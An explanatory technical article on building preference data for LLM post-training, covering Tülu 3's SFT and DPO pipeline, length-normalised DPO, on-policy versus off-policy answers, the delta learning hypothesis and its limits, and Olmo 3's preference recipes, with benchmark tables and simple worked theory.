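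Ai2 took many of the SFT prompts from public collections such as Open Assistant and WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT. These collections contained too little mathematics, programming and precise instruction-following, so Ai2 had language models write more prompts of these kinds. To vary these prompts, it gave the model a short description of a different imaginary person each time. Ai2 kept existing answers if people or strong models had written them, and had GPT-4o write many of the missing ones. The SFT stage was therefore largely distillation, as it had been for Alpaca, but with a much stronger teacher and about eighteen times as many examples.

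### How Ai2 made the preference pairs

Ai2 adapted the method behind UltraFeedback. For each prompt, it picked four models at random from the pool and collected an answer from each. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 on the same four aspects as in UltraFeedback. Ai2 averaged each answer's ratings, as Argilla had done for Notus, and paired the best answer with a random lower-scoring one. For some prompts, Tülu's SFT version wrote one of the two answers in the pair.

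| Prompts in the 8B preference set | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Reused from SFT, with answers from other models only | 96,911 |
| Reused from SFT, with one answer from the student | 19,444 |
| Older Tülu instructions with added constraints | 65,530 |
| UltraFeedback, without the TruthfulQA questions | 41,635 |
| Synthetic instructions with constraints | 19,890 |
| WildChat prompts already used in SFT | 17,207 |
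| WildChat prompts that contain a constraint | 10,792 |

The student wrote an answer in about one in six of the pairs that reused SFT prompts. Ai2's breakdown does not include this figure for the other groups.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of GPT-4o's ratings for the 8B set at about $10,000, or roughly four cents a pair. At the prices Lambert gives for human preferences, one human judgment per pair would have cost at least $270,000. But GPT-4o also wrote some of the answers, as the slides in RLHF Book's *from research to practice* show, so it sometimes rated its own text. If it favoured that text, as LLM judges often do, its answers were chosen more often than they deserved.

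Ai2 made the 19,890 synthetic pairs by having GPT-4o rewrite each prompt to relax one of its constraints, then using the answer to the rewritten prompt as the rejected answer to the original. For example, if the original prompt asks for a summary in exactly three sentences and the rewritten one drops the limit, a good five-sentence summary fails the original prompt only because of its length. The pair teaches the model to respect the limit without anyone rating the two answers.

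GPT-4o's ratings were less reliable for judging whether an answer followed such constraints. Ai2 generated more than 66,000 other pairs with constraints and used a program to check the chosen answers, of which only about 26,000 followed the constraint. Training on these verified pairs raised the IFEval score by just one point and slightly lowered the average over all tests, so Ai2 used an unverified set in the final mix. Unverified pairs can still be useful because DPO only needs the chosen answer to be better than the rejected one.

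### Correcting DPO for length

In ordinary DPO, the log-ratio of an answer is a sum over its tokens. Suppose training makes every token of an answer 1% more probable. The log-ratio then rises by about 1 for a 100-token answer but by about 5 for a 500-token answer, so the model can lower its loss more easily by favouring long answers. Ai2 used a version that divides by length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{norm}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\,\rho_w - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\,\rho_l\right)$$

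As before, $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, and $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are their lengths in tokens. Ai2 set $\beta$ to 5. With this version, the same 1% change adds about 0.05 to the margin whether the answer has 100 tokens or 500.

Ai2 compared several algorithms on UltraFeedback, starting from an early SFT model with an average score of 55.7. Ordinary DPO lowered the average to 55.2, PPO reached at most 55.5, and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, reached 52.9. Only length-normalised DPO improved on the SFT model, with a score of 57.3, but its score depended heavily on the settings: three passes over the data instead of one lowered it to 53.4, and three passes with $\beta = 2$ lowered it to 46.8. Zephyr's chat scores, by contrast, had improved with two extra passes. Settings alone changed the average by about 10 points, which is a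 reason for caution about small differences between datasets.

### What each stage added

Ai2 tested the 8B model after every stage. The last column gives the scores of Meta's own chat model, which has the same base.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 71.2 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 83.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 42.5 |
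| HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 86.3 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 80.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 24.2 |
| Safety (six tests) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 75.2 |
| Average of all twelve scores | 60.4 | 64.4 | 64.8 | 62.2 |

The preference pairs improved the model in much more than conversation. Its AlpacaEval 2 score nearly tripled, and it also gained 8 points on GSM8K and more than 10 on MATH. Geng and colleagues retested the SFT and DPO versions and found almost the same gains in mathematics. The model's TruthfulQA gain is more credible than Zephyr's because Ai2 had removed that test's questions from UltraFeedback.

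For RLVR, Ai2 used the GSM8K and MATH training problems and prompts with checkable constraints. The model gained a further 3.3 points on GSM8K, 1.7 on MATH and 1.3 on IFEval, with little change elsewhere. RLVR had raised the GSM8K score of Siri's small Llama much more, but Tülu had already trained on more than 200,000 worked mathematics examples, so it probably had less room to improve.

The safety score fell by nearly 8 points after SFT but stayed well above that of Meta's model. One reason may be that none of GPT-4o's four ratings measured safety, and neither did UltraFeedback's. None of these tests measured sycophancy, which researchers later examined in retrained Tülu models.

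### Which choices of data mattered

To test whether the student's own answers helped, Ai2 built three preference sets from the same SFT prompts. In the first, other models wrote both answers in each pair. In the second, the student wrote one answer and another model wrote the other. The third mixed pairs from the first two so that each model contributed equally. Including the student's answers gave a better average score than using other models' answers alone. The student wrote at most one answer in each pair, so none of the sets was more than half on-policy.

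Performance also rose on several tests as Ai2 trained on more of a set of unique prompts, from 5% up to 100%. Making more pairs from the same prompts did not help. When Ai2 recombined UltraFeedback's answers into 180,000 or 383,000 pairs instead of 64,000, the average score hardly changed, and the scores on GSM8K, AlpacaEval and a reading test fell slightly.

Ai2 then compared 100,000 prompts that the model had seen in SFT with unused prompts from the same sources. The unused prompts did slightly better, and combining the two did best. But for WildChat alone, reused prompts did better than a combination. The differences between mixtures were small, with fourteen of them giving the 8B model average scores between 60.5 and 62.3.

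The choice of judge made even less difference. Five models rated the same answers to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and Ai2 trained a model on each set of ratings:

| Judge | Average | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 60.4 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 59.9 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 60.1 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 58.2 | 18.6 |

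As a judge, the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B came within 0.1 points of GPT-4o. Ai2 chose GPT-4o because it was easier to use and cheaper per request, not because its ratings were clearly better. A developer who wanted to avoid OpenAI's terms of use could have used Llama instead with almost no loss in performance.

Replacing old answers had a clearer effect. Ai2 generated new answers and ratings for the prompts of three existing datasets, including UltraFeedback and Nvidia's human-rated HelpSteer2. Models trained on the new versions did better than those trained on the originals. This doesn't show that GPT-4o judged better than Nvidia's contractors, because the answers had changed as well as the judge. Ai2's best mixture also beat UltraFeedback, by 1.8 points for the 8B model and 3.3 for the 70B model. Ai2 suspected that the 70B model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's answers came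 from models weaker than the 70B.

Preference pairs aimed at one skill worked only for following instructions. The synthetic pairs with relaxed constraints raised IFEval from 72.1 to 79.1 and the overall average from 60.5 to 60.8. Similar sets for mathematics and programming did not improve their target skills and lowered the average, one to 58.7 and the other to 60.1. Ai2 left both out. The large gains in mathematics under DPO therefore came from the general mixture.

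### The case for the student's own answers

Including some on-policy data gave better results in Ai2's comparison, but the comparison did not show why. One argument is that preference training should correct what the student does. Suppose a student often opens its answers with a needless apology. If the student writes both answers in a pair and only one has the apology, the judge can reject that one, and training makes the opening less likely. If two other models write the answers and neither apologises, training on the pair does not directly discourage the habit.

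Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, gave a mathematical version of this argument. They compared two ways of measuring how far a model's distribution over answers, $\pi$, is from an ideal distribution, $p^*$:

$$D_{\mathrm{forward}} = \sum_y p^*(y)\log\frac{p^*(y)}{\pi(y)}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{reverse}} = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p^*(y)}$$

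The forward measure weights each answer by its probability under the ideal distribution, so it heavily penalises a model for giving any good answer too little probability. SFT on good answers minimises this measure. The reverse measure weights each answer by the model's own probability, so it mainly penalises bad answers that the model gives. On-policy reinforcement learning and some forms of contrastive training (which raises one answer's probability relative to another's) behave more like minimising the reverse measure.

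Suppose there are two good answers and one bad one, with ideal probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Model A gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, while model B gives 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. The forward measure is 0.59 for A and 0.28 for B, so B scores better, even though it gives the bad answer 30% of the time. The reverse measure is 0.40 for A and 0.58 for B, so A scores better. A gives the same good answer 90% of the time and the bad one only 2% of the time. An assistant usually needs only one good answer, so A is the better result.

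Tajwar and colleagues then tested how fresh the model's answers need to be. One task rewarded shorter answers, and the ideal answer was far shorter than the model's usual ones. The model generated new answers before every update at the smallest batch size, but only once every four updates at the largest, so the later updates used stale answers. Fresher answers led to faster improvement. When they instead rewarded answers close to the average length in the dataset, freshness made little difference, because the model was already likely to write such answers.

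The gap widened when the researchers shortened 95% of the answers in the preference data, so that they differed sharply from what the starting model would write. Fresher answers also gave better results in a more realistic test, in which a 1.4-billion-parameter model learned from a reward model that stood in for human preferences. The on-policy methods received no extra labels in these experiments, since the reward model that scored the fresh answers had learned from the same fixed set of preferences that offline methods use. The benefit came from applying that information to the student's current answers.

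PPO did about as well using each answer for eight updates as for one, because it limits the influence of old answers that the current model would no longer write. A simpler method, which trains on the best of several samples, improved with two updates per answer but got worse with many more.

DPO falls between the two approaches. It normally uses a fixed dataset, but it also lowers the probability of rejected answers. Tajwar's group found that lowering this probability helped too, especially when good answers were unlikely at the start, and that its benefits added to those of fresh sampling. They saw support for their account in the results of Sharma and colleagues. When the judge has also written the SFT answers, the best answers are already common in the training data, so the model has less need to search for them.

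### When the student's own answers do worse

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, tested the idea on models at different stages of post-training. They used prompts and answers from UltraFeedback as the off-policy data and had each student answer the same prompts for the on-policy data. The same small ranking model, PairRM, labelled both sets, so the difference in results could not come from using different judges. They then trained each student with two rounds of DPO, trying every combination of the two kinds of data.

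| Training | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B after SFT | Phi-2 2.7B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Others' answers | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Own answers | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Others' answers twice | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Others' answers, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| Own answers, then others' | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
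| Own answers twice | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

These are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length. In the first round, Llama 3 gained three times as much from its own answers as from UltraFeedback's, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own as from UltraFeedback's. But once Zephyr had trained on other models' answers, its own became much more useful, raising its score from 20.8 to 33.3. Phi-2 and Qwen did best with other models' answers in both rounds. The differences for Phi-2 and Pythia are too small to mean much, since a 5% win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points.

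Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, a model hasn't yet learned what the judge prefers and rarely produces it, so it learns most from diverse answers. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, the model already writes fairly good answers, so it gains more from comparisons between high-quality ones. Llama 3 8B Instruct was in the later stage from the start, which is unsurprising because Meta had already trained it on preferences.

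To separate the effect of the answers' properties from that of their authorship, the researchers also trained Zephyr on answers from Llama 3. These answers were off-policy for Zephyr, but they were less diverse than UltraFeedback's because they came from a single model, and they were of higher quality. In the first round they raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, about as much as its own answers did (5.6) and much less than UltraFeedback's (12.7). After a round on UltraFeedback, Llama's answers added 8.6 points, Zephyr's own added 12.5 and more UltraFeedback added only 3.0. Another model's answers could therefore provide much of the apparent advantage of on-policy data. Zephyr's own answers kept a 4-point lead over Llama's in the second round, but without the correction for length the two were almost equal, at 36.9 and 37.0.

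Differences in quality, rather than diversity, may explain the first round. Answers from different models probably also differ more in quality than two answers from the same model, so UltraFeedback's pairs may have given Zephyr a clearer signal about which answer was better. This comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

Sun and colleagues also propose a simple test for choosing the data. For each prompt, PairRM compares two of the student's answers with two from the existing dataset, making four comparisons. If the dataset's answers win more often, the developer should train on them. Otherwise, the student should generate the training data. At the start, Llama 3's answers won 62% of comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. After one round of training on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's share rose to 66%.

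The test picked the better data in 14 of 15 cases (five models at three starting points each). The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers. It won 58% of comparisons but then gained more from UltraFeedback. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the quality of Zephyr's answers, which lost slightly to UltraFeedback's once they corrected for length. That explanation suggests that the test can favor longer answers even when they aren't better.

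The results were similar with SLiC-HF, another method of preference training, except that Llama 3's score fell from 28.9 to 12.7 when it trained on UltraFeedback and then on its own answers. With DPO, the same order had raised the score to 40.6. The study measured success only with AlpacaEval 2, so its advice may not apply to mathematics or factual knowledge.

### When the two studies agree

The studies appear to conflict. Tajwar's group found on-policy sampling most useful when the starting model was unlikely to write good answers, while Sun's group found it least useful for weak models, which presumably are also unlikely to write them.

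The results differ partly because the two studies compared different things. Tajwar and colleagues mostly compared fresh answers with stale ones from the same model, while Sun and colleagues compared the student's answers with those of other models, many of them stronger. Fresh samples can beat stale ones even if a weak model learns more from GPT-4's answers than from its own.

The result also depends on how the student can reach a good answer. In the task that rewarded short answers, almost any batch contained some answers shorter than others. The reward model could pick them out, and the improved student could then write new answers. Sun's students wrote their answers only once per round. If both of a weak student's answers to a prompt are poor, training it to prefer the better one teaches it little about what a good answer looks like. Sharma's simulation had shown the same problem.

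The two accounts therefore agree when the student sometimes writes answers clearly better than its usual ones and the judge can recognise them. Llama 3 met this condition at the start, and Zephyr met it after a round of training on other models' answers. It makes sense to train a weaker student on other models' answers first and on its own later. Rafailov and colleagues gave similar advice for reusing public preference data.

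Ai2 put both kinds of answer into a single DPO run instead of training in that order, and the earlier SFT had already exposed Tülu to a great deal of GPT-4o's writing. Sun and colleagues suggest that gradual blends might work better than a sharp switch, but they did not test any. The student's own writing was also not essential to Tülu 3's scores. Geng and colleagues later replaced the whole preference set with answers from two small Qwen models and matched the original average score (63.4 against 63.0).

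## Delta learning: preference pairs made by weaker models

In July 2025, Geng and colleagues, mostly from the University of Washington and Ai2, proposed that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers (the delta) even if it could learn nothing useful from either answer alone. They call this the delta learning hypothesis, and the largest test of it used the two small Qwen models that matched Tülu 3's preference data.

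In a suitable pair, the chosen answer is no better than what the student already writes. The hypothesis predicts that SFT on this answer will harm the student or at best have no effect, but that preference training on the pair will raise the student above the answer's level. DPO makes this possible because its loss only compares the two answers. If the hypothesis is right, developers can keep improving a model even when they have no stronger model to teach it.

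### Weak answers and a stronger student

Geng's group first removed the strong models from UltraFeedback, the preference set behind Zephyr. They dropped every answer from a model rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. This excluded GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and left Vicuna 33B, rated 1091, as the best remaining writer. The students were two of Meta's newer chat models, rated 1103 and 1176. The scores are averages over eight tests:

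| Student | No further training | SFT on the chosen answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT on the chosen answers taught the students to write like weaker models, and the 8B model's IFEval score fell from 78.2 to 59.9. DPO used the same chosen answers and slightly improved both models. However, GPT-4 labelled the pairs, so this test shows that DPO can work with weak answers but not whether it can work with a weak judge.

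In the next experiment, "quality" meant the number of bold headings in an answer, which a program can count. When a prompt asked for bold sections, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average. The group then trained it on about 16,000 examples with fixed numbers of headings:

| Method | Headings in chosen answer | Headings in rejected answer | Headings the model wrote afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
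| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings predictably reduced the number of headings. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81, and in one example the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The model had learned that more headings are better, and the data set no upper limit. The group also picked the training settings that did best on separate prompts, which probably favoured extreme results. The test supports the hypothesis, but it also shows how far DPO can exaggerate any difference between chosen and rejected answers.

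In a third experiment, the paired answers differed in general quality instead of a single habit. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 50,000 prompts, and the group paired its answers with worse ones from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. The student had written all the chosen answers, so none could be better than its own work. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the student's average from 63.9 to 62.7, while DPO on the pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven of the eight tests. DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. These effects are small but in the predicted directions.

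### Two small models instead of a pool and a judge

For the full-scale test, Geng and colleagues kept Tülu 3's SFT model and its prompts, about 265,000 after they removed duplicates. They replaced the original preference data with pairs in which one small model wrote every chosen answer and the next smaller model in the same family wrote every rejected one. No judge compared the answers, because the label depended only on which model was larger.

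| Preference pairs | Average score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu 3 8B after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Various, many much stronger | 63.0 |

One pair from the best set concerns a child who brings 30 cupcakes to school. The class has 27 students, three of them absent, plus a teacher and an aide. Both models calculated that 24 students were present. The 3B model added the two adults and correctly found four cupcakes left over, while the 1.5B model left out the adults and answered six. The solutions differ only in that step, so the student model learns from the pair to count everyone. In other pairs, the larger model gave more detail, or explained its reasoning where the smaller one gave only an answer.

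The 0.4-point lead over the original data means little, since 63.4 is the best of five runs with different random seeds. The two datasets also tie when AlpacaEval 2, which uses an LLM judge, is excluded. Training on either one then raises the average from 61.7 to 66.1.

Qwen 2.5 3B was about as good as the student on average but much better at mathematics, scoring 63.1 on MATH against the student's 31.2. Tülu could therefore have learned some mathematics directly from its chosen answers. The smaller Qwen pair's GSM8K results are cleaner evidence for delta learning. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 66.2, well below the student's 76.0, yet training the student to prefer its answers to the 0.5B model's raised the student's score to 79.8.

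Model size was a good substitute for a judge. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, and relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o's verdicts gave an average of 62.9. The recipe also raised the average of a second student, the earlier Ai2 model OLMo 2 7B, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for OLMo 2's own preference data. Generating the answers took about 6% of the computation used for the original Tülu 3 answers.

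The results for safety were worse. Tülu's average on six safety tests fell from 93.2 to 85.5 with the best Qwen pairs, against 87.3 with the original data. Almost all of the loss was in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Geng and colleagues note that Qwen 2.5 3B resisted jailbreaks less well than the 1.5B model (57.6 against 71.1), so on this skill the labels favoured the worse model. This can't fully explain the loss, because Llama 3.2 3B resisted jailbreaks better than the 1B model, and training on that pair still lowered Tülu's resistance from 90.1 to 82.0. The researchers suspected that Tülu 3's prompts also contributed, since the original pairs used the same prompts and also lowered the safety average.

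### How large the gap has to be

The Qwen 2.5 family has seven chat models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which gives 21 pairs of a larger and a smaller model. Geng's group used 100,000 prompts to build a preference set from each pair and trained Tülu's SFT model on each set. To measure the quality gap within each pair, they had GPT-4o score 10,000 answers from every Qwen model on a scale from 1 to 5.

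Larger gaps gave better students up to about 0.55 points, after which the results levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend. Its gap and that of the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs were both above this threshold, which helps explain why the two sets performed alike even though GPT-4o rated the chosen answers 4.44 in one set and 3.98 in the other.

Pairs with chosen answers from Qwen 1.5B helped less than the gap between chosen and rejected answers would predict, probably because that model was so much weaker than the student. Once the chosen answers were about as good as the student's own, better ones added little. SFT, by contrast, helped only if the model that wrote the answers was stronger than the student, and it helped more the stronger that model was. But even SFT on answers from the 72B model improved the student less than DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model. Tülu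 may have had little left to gain from imitation because it had already learned from GPT-4o's answers in its first round of SFT.

Training on two of the 21 sets made the student worse. In both, the 72B model had written the chosen answers, and the 32B or the 14B model had written the rejected ones. During training, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell, which the DPO loss permits. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is most harmful when both answers are much better than the student's own, because the student then learns to avoid good behaviour. They left open what, besides its size, makes the gap between chosen and rejected answers useful.

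### Why two poor teachers can point the right way

To explain the effect, the group proved a theorem about logistic regression, a much simpler learner. The model multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the sum is positive. One set of weights always gives the right answer, and the student and two teachers each have imperfect weights. For every example, the student trains to prefer the better teacher's answer to the worse teacher's.

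If the teachers agree, their labels cancel out and the student learns nothing from that example. If they disagree, it moves towards the better teacher. Averaged over many examples, training adds to the student's weights a multiple of the better teacher's weights minus the worse teacher's. The subtraction removes any error that both teachers make to the same degree. It leaves the better teacher's extra share of the truth, along with whatever errors the two don't share. At first, the student improves if

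$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)\,(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\, e$$

Each $\alpha$ measures how closely a set of weights points in the true direction, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect. The subscripts stand for the better teacher ($c$, which supplies the chosen label), the worse teacher ($r$) and the student before training (0). The left side is the useful signal. On the right, $e$ measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's existing errors.

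Suppose there are three inputs and only the first matters, so the true weights are (1, 0, 0). A student with weights (0.8, 0.6, 0) is right about 80% of the time. Two weaker teachers have weights (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.3, 0, 0.95), and are right about 70% and 60% of the time. Subtracting the second teacher's weights from the first's gives (0.3, 0, −0.15). Adding that difference to the student's weights gives (1.1, 0.6, −0.15), which makes the student right about 84% of the time. The student's original error was its weight on the second input, which neither teacher uses, so $e$ is 0.

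Now suppose the better teacher makes the same kind of error as the student, with weights (0.6, 0.8, 0). It is still right 70% of the time, but the difference between the teachers becomes (0.3, 0.8, −0.95). Training moves the student to (1.1, 1.4, −0.95), which strengthens its mistaken reliance on the second input, and the student is now right only about 68% of the time. The useful signal is still 0.108, but the right side has grown from 0 to 0.384.

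Geng and colleagues showed that such overlap is rare if there are many inputs and the teachers' errors are random. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers at 70% and 60%, more than 2,000 inputs are enough for at least 90% of teacher pairs to help. Training also has to stop early enough, because the student eventually learns the teachers' errors too. The gain shrinks as the student approaches perfection, since $1 - \alpha_0^2$ approaches 0.

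The assumption that errors are random is the hardest to apply to language models. Models trained on much the same web text as the student are likely to share some of its mistakes. If the same two models write every pair, their responses may also differ in the same irrelevant way on every prompt, a weakness that later critics examined.

### Olmo 3: when imitation stopped helping

Ai2 adopted the method for Olmo 3, a family of models with fully public training data, which it describes in *Olmo 3* (2025). Olmo 3 Think writes out long reasoning before its answer, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. The Think model had already been through SFT on about 2.3 million examples, many with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. Ai2 then tried two ways of using new answers from Qwen3 32B on a 7B development version:

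| Training | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First SFT only | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| Further SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO, Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Further SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered every score. Preference tuning on the same answers, each paired with a much worse one from Qwen3 0.6B, raised the average score but made instruction-following worse. Ai2 conjectured that the model had already learned from better answers than Qwen3 32B's, so imitating these no longer helped.

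This is not quite the situation in Geng's hypothesis, because Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on these tests and was far stronger than the student, which didn't surpass it. But the result does show that DPO can improve a model using answers that no longer help when the model is trained to copy them. After DPO, the model also solved more AIME problems when it had up to 32 attempts at each, so DPO did more than make it consistent on problems it could already solve.

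The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning. In single runs, going straight from SFT to RLVR gave an average of 71.9, while adding the DPO stage in between gave 74.1.

For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ai2 first tried to modernise the older recipe, with newer models writing the answers and GPT-4.1 judging them. This did no better than the data from OLMo 2. Ai2 suspected that the new writers were all so good that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. It then deliberately made the rejected answers worse:

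| Preference data for a 7B development model | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2's preference data | 55.5 |
| Newer writers, judged by GPT-4.1 | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models among the writers for every prompt | 56.3 |
| The same, always rejecting the worst answer | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 |
| The last two combined | 60.4 |

Zephyr's developers had wanted some pairs that were hard to tell apart, but Ai2, which used much stronger models to write the responses, needed pairs that were easy to tell apart. The model also learned different things from the two kinds of data. On BIG-Bench Hard, it scored 53.6 when trained on the judged pairs alone, 49.5 on the Qwen pairs alone, and 66.9 on both together.

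Ai2 found that in a fifth of the Qwen pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one, so the student learned to be wordy. For chat prompts and longer conversations, Ai2 therefore kept only pairs whose lengths differed by 100 tokens or less. This lowered mathematics scores somewhat at first, but the more concise model did better after reinforcement learning. Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles stopped rising after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. This is consistent with the theorem, which implies that training for too long can do harm. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that such pairs can also increase sycophancy, which Ai2 did not test.

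### When style gives away the label

If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the student can lower its loss just by learning which model wrote each answer, without learning anything about quality. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) worked out how strong this shortcut can be.

Take any habit that has nothing to do with quality, such as putting the result in bold. Suppose someone tries to guess which answer is the chosen one by looking only for that habit. If just one answer has it, they pick the answer from the side that shows the habit more often. If both have it or neither does, they toss a coin. The accuracy of these guesses is

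$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

where $f$ is the habit, and $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the shares of chosen and rejected answers that have it. Suppose the larger model writes the result in bold 80% of the time and the smaller one 30% of the time. Only the chosen answer has the habit in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs, and only the rejected answer has it in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. In the other 38%, the coin is right half the time, which adds 19 points. The guesser is right in 56 + 19 = 75% of pairs without reading the content. More data from the same two models leaves this figure unchanged.

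Averages over a whole dataset can hide the problem. Suppose the larger model uses bold in 80% of its mathematics answers and 30% of its programming answers, and these percentages are reversed for the smaller model. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, both models use bold 55% of the time, and guessing which answer came from the larger model by its use of bold is 50% accurate overall. But the student can identify the subject from the prompt, so it can still use bold to reach 75% accuracy within each subject.

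Using a varied pool of models weakens the shortcut, because the same model sometimes writes the chosen answer and sometimes the rejected one. But it doesn't remove traits that correlate with quality. If stronger models tend to write longer answers, length will still predict the label however many models are used.

### One pair against many generators

To test this, Curci and colleagues took the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which many models wrote the answers and an LLM judge ranked them. They kept the prompts but replaced all the answers with those of a single larger and smaller model, labelled by size. They then trained OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model for which Ai2 had designed the data, and measured the change in its average on four tests from a starting score of 38.75:

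| Who wrote the answers | Change in average |
|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | +0.46 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | −0.88 |
| Average of the five single pairs | −0.14 |

The group found a similar pattern in six finished chat models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The original data improved all six by 0.5 to 3.8 points. Answers from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B made three of the models worse and helped the other three less than the original data did.

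During training, the students learned to rank the single-model pairs correctly about 27% more often than the original pairs, but they did no better on the tests. Curci and colleagues took this as a sign that the students were exploiting style. But pairs with a larger gap in real quality would also be easier to rank, and the group assumed, without measuring it, that this gap was the same in both datasets.

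The answers themselves provide more direct evidence. Qwen3 4B's answer was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs, whereas the chosen answer was longer in only 55% of the original pairs. The OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length bias and still gave poor results, so the group looked at eleven other features of their answers to arithmetic problems, including bold text, numbered lists and boxed results. For one OLMo 2 pair, a simple classifier using only these features could rank a chosen answer above a rejected one 83% of the time. For a more extreme pair, it did so every time. This shows that the shortcut existed but doesn't establish that it caused the poor scores. The group thought removing every such feature from a large, varied dataset would be impractical.

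Instead, they tested whether more writers would help without a judge. They sorted nine models into three tiers by their scores on IFEval, GSM8K and MBPP, a programming test. For each prompt, a model from a higher tier wrote the chosen answer and one from a lower tier the rejected answer. The table gives the change in each student's average over seven tests:

| Student | Single pairs, on average | Nine writers, no judge | Original data, with a judge |
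|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B Instruct | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B Chat | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Three of the four students gained more from nine writers than from single pairs, but all four still scored well below what the original data achieved. Most of the extra gain came on IFEval, one of the tests the group had used to sort the writers. No test questions leaked into the training data, but the sorting favoured answers from models that follow instructions well. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better labels rather than greater variety.

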